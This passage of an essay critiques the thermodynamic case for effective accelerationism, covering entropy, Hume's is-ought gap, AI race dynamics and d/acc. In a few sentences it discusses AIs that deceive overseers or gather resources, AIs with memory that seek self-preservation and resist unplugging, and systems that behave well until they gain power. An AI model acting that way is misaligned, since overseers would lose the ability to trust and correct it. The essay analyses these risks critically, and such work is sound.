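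Someone could drop England's theory and simply claim that the universe favours whatever produces the most entropy. That would not favour civilizations. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, estimated where the entropy is, in units of Boltzmann's constant k:

| Where the entropy is | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon | 2.6 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
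| Photons, mostly left over from the Big Bang | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ |

The cosmic event horizon is the boundary beyond which light emitted now will never reach us. Physicists assign it an entropy in proportion to its area, as they do for the horizon of a black hole, but they can choose whether to count it in the universe's total. The expansion of the universe produces more entropy than anything else if the horizon is counted. Otherwise black holes produce the most, and life's contribution is negligible in either case.

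Black holes dominate in entropy because they are so cold. A joule of heat absorbed at temperature T adds 1/T of entropy, and a black hole of 100 million solar masses is colder than 10⁻¹⁵ kelvin. The essay makes the comparison with bacteria. By England's figures for *E. coli*, dropping the bacteria's food into a black hole of the Sun's mass would add about 10²⁰ times more entropy than letting them grow on it.

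In the comments, dr_s gives a more striking example. A civilization that uses the whole power of its galaxy learns that two black holes, each of three solar masses, will merge near an inhabited system, and it prevents the merger. A black hole's entropy is 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k times the square of its mass in Suns. Before the merger the total would be proportional to 3² + 3² = 18, and afterwards to 6² = 36, so by preventing it the civilization forgoes about 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k. (The true figure is slightly lower, because gravitational waves carry away some of the mass.)

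According to dr_s, this equals over three trillion years of the civilization's own entropy production. The result depends on how much power a galaxy supplies. A type III civilization that uses 10³⁶ watts and radiates its heat at the 2.7 kelvin of the night sky produces about 8 × 10⁶⁵ k of entropy a year, so it would need about 2 trillion years to produce the same amount. With Kardashev's original figure of 4 × 10³⁷ watts, which Gurses (2026) quotes in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, the time falls to about 56 billion years. Even that is four times the age of the universe, so one rescue would cancel all the entropy the civilization had ever added.

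Black holes can produce far more entropy than stars, but that doesn't mean the universe favours them. Izaurieta and colleagues calculate that a gas cloud of 100,000 solar masses would produce about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ times more entropy by collapsing into a single black hole than by forming stars that shine for 10 billion years, yet such clouds nearly always form stars. A cloud can collapse whole only if something stops it from cooling efficiently, so the route to the most entropy begins with less dissipation. They estimate that black holes in the early universe produced entropy at roughly a hundred-thousandth of the rate that gravity and gas physics would have allowed. The second law permits both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how fast the gas cools and collapses.

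A weaker form of P3 could survive. Another commenter suggested drawing the boundary around a patch of air 100 metres above the ground, where sunlight mostly passes through. Something that grew into that space and caught the light would dissipate more energy there than empty air does, even though the ground would have absorbed the same light anyway. In some systems that meet England's assumptions, this may be enough to favour complex structures. dr_s accepts that life on a planet might maximize entropy production within tight constraints, since the barrier to turning the Earth into a black hole is enormous. But a tendency that holds only inside well-chosen boundaries cannot support P3, which is about the future of civilization as a whole.

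### Energy captured, entropy produced and time survived

The free energy a system captures, the entropy it produces and how long it lasts often don't rise together, though the argument for e/acc treats them as if they do. For example, solar panels on dark rock capture free energy that would otherwise go unused, but they hardly change the entropy produced, because the rock would have turned the same light into heat.

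Energy-saving chips are a setback if progress is measured by free energy use or entropy production, but a large advance if it is measured by how long a system can keep running. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and new chips let it do the same work on 10. Its free energy use falls by nine-tenths, as does its entropy production, from about 330,000 joules per kelvin each second to 33,000 at room temperature. On a fixed stock of fuel, it can run ten times as long.

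The usual reply is that cheaper computing leads people to do more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the data centre's customers wanted twenty times as much computing at the new price, its power use would double to 200 megawatts. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* calls such a backfire "highly probable" when efficiency improves in one part of a larger, connected system. Gurses estimates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen about 500-billion-fold since 1950, yet data centres drew an average of 55 billion watts in 2025.

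So Verdon can sell efficient chips and expect total energy use to rise without contradicting himself. But the rebound depends on how much more computing people want when the price falls, and no law of physics determines that. Han and colleagues take the reply further, speculating that civilizations beyond type II would use computers that give off almost no heat, while entropy production kept rising elsewhere. Such a civilization might produce so little detectable waste heat that it would be hard to see. This makes the principle very hard to test, because it fits both highly visible civilizations and nearly invisible ones.

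In the latest version of his argument, Verdon starts from persistence and uses Karl Friston's theory to connect it to energy. The two kinds of free energy in this argument are easy to confuse. The thermodynamic kind is measured in joules, but variational free energy is a pure number:

F_var = −ln p(o) + D.

Here p(o) is the probability that an organism's internal model assigns to what the organism senses. D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's estimate of the hidden causes is from the best estimate its model allows. If an animal's model gives a sound a probability of 40%, the first term is 0.92. If the animal guesses badly about what made the sound, D might add 0.05, which a better guess would remove. Like thermodynamic free energy, F_var can be written as an average "energy" minus an entropy, but this "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability. Lowering F_var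 improves the animal's predictions, but F_var alone doesn't show how much fuel the animal has or needs.

Prediction and dissipation may still be linked. Sakthivadivel's *Variational inference and dissipative adaptation* models a self-organizing system that has energy flowing through it and infers what its environment is doing, though the basic result is "a purely mathematical statement" about statistics. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) showed a physical connection: a system loses efficiency when it stores information about its past that doesn't help it predict the future. Better prediction therefore goes with less waste, whereas dissipative adaptation favours structures that absorb and dissipate more energy. Ueltzhöffer's *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) examines these opposing pressures together.

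Verdon claims only that persistence is correlated with capturing free energy, and this is probably true over some range. A civilization with plenty of power could deflect an asteroid that would destroy one with less. But bacterial spores capture almost no energy, and they can survive for many years because they use so little.

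## Whether a physical tendency gives a reason to speed up technology

Even if P1 to P3 were true, and thermodynamics made larger and smarter civilizations far more likely, that would only be a forecast. A forecast gives people a reason to act only when combined with what they want. The same forecast of rain can give a farmer a reason to sow and a family a reason to cancel its picnic. P4, the claim that we should go along with the tendency, therefore needs its own defence.

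### From what is likely to what is good

The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Logically, "This pill lowers blood pressure" does not imply that a patient ought to take it. The conclusion follows if we add that she ought to protect her heart, but that premise contains an "ought", and none of P1 to P3 does.

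A doctor might refuse to cure a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her body to break down and return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil, where younger organisms need them. His chemistry may be correct, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to refuse.

A defender of e/acc can answer that the Notes favour the growth of life and intelligence, not accepting whatever happens, so the doctor should treat the patient. That is a fair reading, but it relies on a preference for life over decay, and the second law permits both. If the goal were to produce entropy, feeding black holes would be a better way to do it, because they produce far more than life does.

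Verdon replied to Hume's point in a Twitter thread. He wrote that one can derive "what ought to be (what is probable)" from the equations of non-equilibrium thermodynamics, then admitted to "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions". In English, "ought" can mean that something is likely, as in "the train ought to arrive at noon", or that someone would be wrong not to do it, as in "the driver ought to stay sober".

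A more serious argument starts from competition between cultures. People judge what they ought to do by their values, which they get largely from their culture, and the values that survive will be the ones that help their holders grow. Verdon regards this "memetic fitness", the success of ideas at spreading, as a by-product of dissipative adaptation. So in the long run, what people think they ought to do should converge on what physics makes probable.

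Even if that is good history, it only predicts which values people will hold. Empires often grew by enslaving their neighbours, but that doesn't show the neighbours were wrong to object. And if survival so far shows that a value is sound, then caring for the sick, caution about new drugs and the taste for regulation that Verdon opposes are sound too, since they all came out of the same competition between cultures. If only survival in the distant future counts, nobody knows yet which values to adopt.

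The link from energy use to population growth is also weak. South Koreans use far more energy per person than their grandparents did, but they have fewer than one child per woman.

### Persistence instead of pleasure

Verdon's second reply is that pleasure and pain are only noisy estimates of persistence. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics and that he is trying to make civilization last as long as possible.

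This treats pain like the needle on a fuel gauge. A driver wants the needle to point to "full" only because that means there is fuel in the tank, and gluing it there would leave him stranded. But the doctor may also have a patient whom no treatment can save. Her pain no longer warns her of anything she can avoid, so on the fuel-gauge view there is no point in relieving it. Yet most people think relief matters most at that stage. Why a feeling evolved is a separate question from why it matters. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but couples who use contraception are not making a mistake when they act on it.

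Verdon has a stronger argument when he objects to a future of people stimulating their own pleasure centres. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar case in 1974, asking whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experience we liked. Many people say no, usually because they want to do things and know people, not merely seem to. That counts against pleasure as the only good, but it doesn't support valuing persistence, since a granite boulder can persist without doing or knowing anything.

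Verdon's own judgements also go beyond persistence. He described to Hsu a world government that uses a single AI to manufacture consent, and said "I would rather die than let that outcome happen", though he also mentioned moving to Mars as an alternative. He predicted that such a regime would be too backward to stop an asteroid, so he might say that he really objects to its short life. But he also called it "no way to live", and elsewhere in the conversation he wanted to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. These decent reactions come from valuing freedom and caring about suffering.

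### Accelerate or die

P4 is stronger as conditional advice: someone who wants to last should speed up if faster rivals will push aside anyone who slows down. This avoids Hume's objection, because the wish to last supplies the "ought". Hsu imagined a world split into two regions, one restricting AI and the other letting it develop freely, and he and Verdon agreed that the second would come to dominate. Verdon added that being an accelerationist gives a person a literal evolutionary advantage, because people who build useful things gain money and status and are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas.

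The claim about genes is doubtful. Hsu joked that anyone who dislikes the race can join the Amish, but the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, even though the Amish restrict technology more than almost anyone else in America. Their growth doesn't refute the claim about whole countries, because they are protected by a state with a modern army.

Advice to speed up can be right for each country and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two countries each score 9 if both develop AI slowly and 5 if both race. If only one races, it scores 10 and the other scores 2. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 5 instead of 9. If AI is dangerous enough for these numbers to be roughly right, the fact that slow countries lose is as much a reason for a binding agreement as for speed.

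Verdon doesn't believe countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. If America and China promised to pause, he said, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because the gains are too large, and enforcement would require a world government watching every chip and basement. This is a serious objection about politics and detection. The largest training runs now need data centres that draw as much power as a city, which are hard to hide. More efficient hardware would make hiding them easier, and Verdon hopes his own chips will yield 10,000 times more intelligence per watt.

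Verdon expects some people to stay biological, others to merge with machines, and some machines to have no tie to humans. If only those machines thrive, a person who sped up technology so that humanity would last will have failed.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next century at about one in a million. Waiting ten more years for technology that could prevent this would therefore add about one in ten million to the risk. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and feared only asteroids and AI, should accept the wait if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. The better argument for speeding up technology is that about 60 million people die every year, and faster medical progress could save some of them. This argument rests on sympathy for those people rather than on thermodynamics.

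### Can something inevitable need help?

Verdon told Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody has "the power to stop progress". Later in the interview, he said the world is "way more steerable than you think" and that without his movement the outcome would probably have been pretty bad.

The claim that civilization will inevitably climb the Kardashev scale is consistent with the call to accelerate. Verdon thinks that some people may refuse to climb it but that others will do so in their place. If so, the outcome is fixed, but who reaches it, how they do so and how much suffering is involved are still open. This removes most of the urgency from the call to accelerate, because if civilization will get there anyway, people can only affect how it gets there, which safety researchers also care about.

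Merlo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Beyond fatalism*, reject what they call "accelerationist fatalism", the belief that energy use must keep rising whatever people decide. They test this belief on an example that a supporter of maximum entropy production had offered. A warm house in winter loses heat slowly through its walls and quickly through an open window, so heat seems to take the fastest way out. But somebody has to open the window, however large the difference in temperature, and people build houses to keep heat in. Merlo and Barandiaran argue that living things set their own goals, which the flow of energy does not dictate. They add that principles of maximum power or entropy production describe an optimum under given constraints, not endless growth.

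Verdon's other reason for discouraging fear does not depend on inevitability. He believes in "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can bring about what it describes. He thinks people obsessed with AI disaster make it more likely, for instance by training models on dangerous skills to study them. That can happen, but warnings often help prevent what they predict. Verdon himself illustrated anxiety with a water bottle at the edge of a table, and someone who worries that it will fall can move it. Chemists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering.

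### What competition would select

Two writers on AI risk start from the premise that selection acts on minds and machines, which is close to P2, and conclude that we should not leave selection unchecked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), described two ways competition could produce ever more capable systems and eliminate what we value. In one, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs, because doing so helps them compete, until no conscious being is left. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that only work multiply, while play, art and love die out because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom thought that preventing these outcomes might take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which is the arrangement Verdon fears most. A singleton could be a democratic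 government.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on AI systems. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates because of those traits. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since developers copy some models, alter them and drop others. Companies under pressure from rivals will give their AIs more freedom to act, and AIs that gather resources or deceive their overseers may spread best. Hendrycks doubted that the usual sources of kindness would protect people, because an AI is not our kin and gains little from trading favours with people who have little to offer.

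Selection doesn't have to turn out that way. People made dogs out of wolves by choosing which animals bred, and AI companies choose which models to copy. The danger grows as AIs make more of these choices themselves, or as companies feel that competition leaves them no choice.

Verdon told Hsu that people who fear AI imagine it as a greedy human. Today's systems, he said, start up with a few notes, do some work and shut down, with little or no interest in surviving. He allowed that AIs with lasting memories might want to persist, and warned that threatening to unplug them would then make them hostile. But his own theory is that every system tries to keep existing. If so, AIs with lasting memories would acquire the survival drive that Hendrycks expects, even if no one threatened them.

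He proposes competition among many AIs of similar strength as a safeguard, because he thinks trade between them would turn self-interest into what he called "emergent altruism". He also wants Americans to have a right to own AI hardware, modelled on their right to bear arms.

A balance of this kind could well stop one AI or one government from seizing everything, but it would not stop the AIs collectively from leaving humans behind. Trade protects those who have something to sell at a price they can live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because engines did their work more cheaply, even though the animals could still pull. Humans, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so much depends on whether those rights last once human labour is worth little.

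The Notes answer Bostrom's first scenario by claiming that "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones. Philosophers usually define a zombie as a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Such a duplicate would behave exactly as the person does, so it could not be at a disadvantage. The founders must be using the word more loosely, to mean an intelligent machine that is built differently from us and feels nothing.

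Evolution produced conscious animals, which gives their claim some support, since consciousness may have been useful or may accompany something useful. But engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to work with nerve cells, so they may be able to build intelligence without consciousness. Aeroplanes outfly birds without having feathers, and chess programs beat every human without, as far as anyone can tell, being conscious. Nobody knows whether general intelligence is also possible without consciousness. Even if their claim is true, it doesn't rule out Bostrom's second scenario, in which the tireless workers are conscious.

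### Variation, markets and rules

P5 connects this competition to policy, partly through Ronald Fisher's theorem of 1930. The theorem is narrower than the founders' use of it suggests:

change in mean fitness due to selection = V_A / w̄.

Here w̄ is the population's mean fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring, and V_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part due to the average effects of individual genes. If a population has a mean fitness of 1 and a total variance in fitness of 0.10, of which 0.04 is additive, selection raises mean fitness by 4% in a generation. The other 0.06 comes from luck, surroundings and particular combinations of genes, and doesn't contribute to this increase.

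The theorem also covers only part of the change in fitness. If selection raises a population's average fitness by about 4%, but rivals or parasites also improve and cut everyone's fitness by 5%, the population ends up about 1% worse off.

Markets resemble natural selection in some respects. Firms differ, the successful ones expand, and others copy them. But much of the difference between firms is luck, which nobody can copy. Fitness also only means success at multiplying, so a firm can become fitter by dumping its waste in a river. A rule against dumping changes which firms succeed without making them all alike. Living things don't maximize variation. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it, leaving about one error per billion letters, because most errors do harm.

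Verdon also compared civilization to an investor, who must take risks for wealth to compound. A bet that each year either gains 50% or loses 40%, with equal odds, gains 5% a year on average. But a good year followed by a bad one turns 100 into 150 and then into 90, so someone who stakes everything every year will probably end up poor. Spreading the money over many independent bets of this kind brings the return close to 5%.

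Verdon said that genetic variation exists because "we're hedging our bets". Hedging helps because varied bets reduce harmful variance in the total outcome. His case for having many firms and ideas is therefore sound when each failure stays small. It does not extend to a failure that could destroy human civilization, because there is no second one from which selection could start again.

Hsu suggested preventing only the worst outcomes, which Verdon rejected because he thinks that inventions and disasters share a source. Drug trials suggest that Hsu's approach can work, though with drawbacks. Researchers give a new drug to a few dozen people before they give it to thousands, which limits the harm from a bad drug without anyone having to know in advance which drug will be a breakthrough. But trials also delay good drugs, and some never reach patients. For AI, the approach depends largely on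 whether small trials reveal the danger, since a capable system might behave well until it has more power.

Verdon would allow a central authority to set one or two broad numbers. This would rule out an agency that approves every design, but might still permit a simple requirement that companies test their most powerful models before release, or insure themselves against damage the models cause.

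Verdon debated market dynamics and regulation with Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in early 2024. Leahy argued for regulation, and Verdon stressed the dangers of heavy legislation and central control. Economists have a standard reason to side with Leahy on at least some risks. A company that takes a small chance of killing everyone would keep the profits if all went well but could never pay for the damage if it didn't, so the price of its product doesn't reflect most of the risk.

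Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralized". Buterin shares Verdon's distrust of concentrated power and likes most technology, but thinks that people must choose which kinds to speed up, because pursuing profit won't by itself lead them to the right ones. His favourites include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure computers. Some investors have taken up the idea. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, advertised a programme that pays founders of defensive companies a stipend for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

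The March 2026 debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) centered on whether anyone can steer acceleration. d/acc favors defensive technologies, which are often hard to identify, since an AI that finds security holes helps both attackers and the people fixing the holes. But d/acc does give a reason to prefer one technology over another. Comparing technologies by the free energy they capture provides no such reason, because a vaccine factory and a bioweapons laboratory may use the same amount of power.
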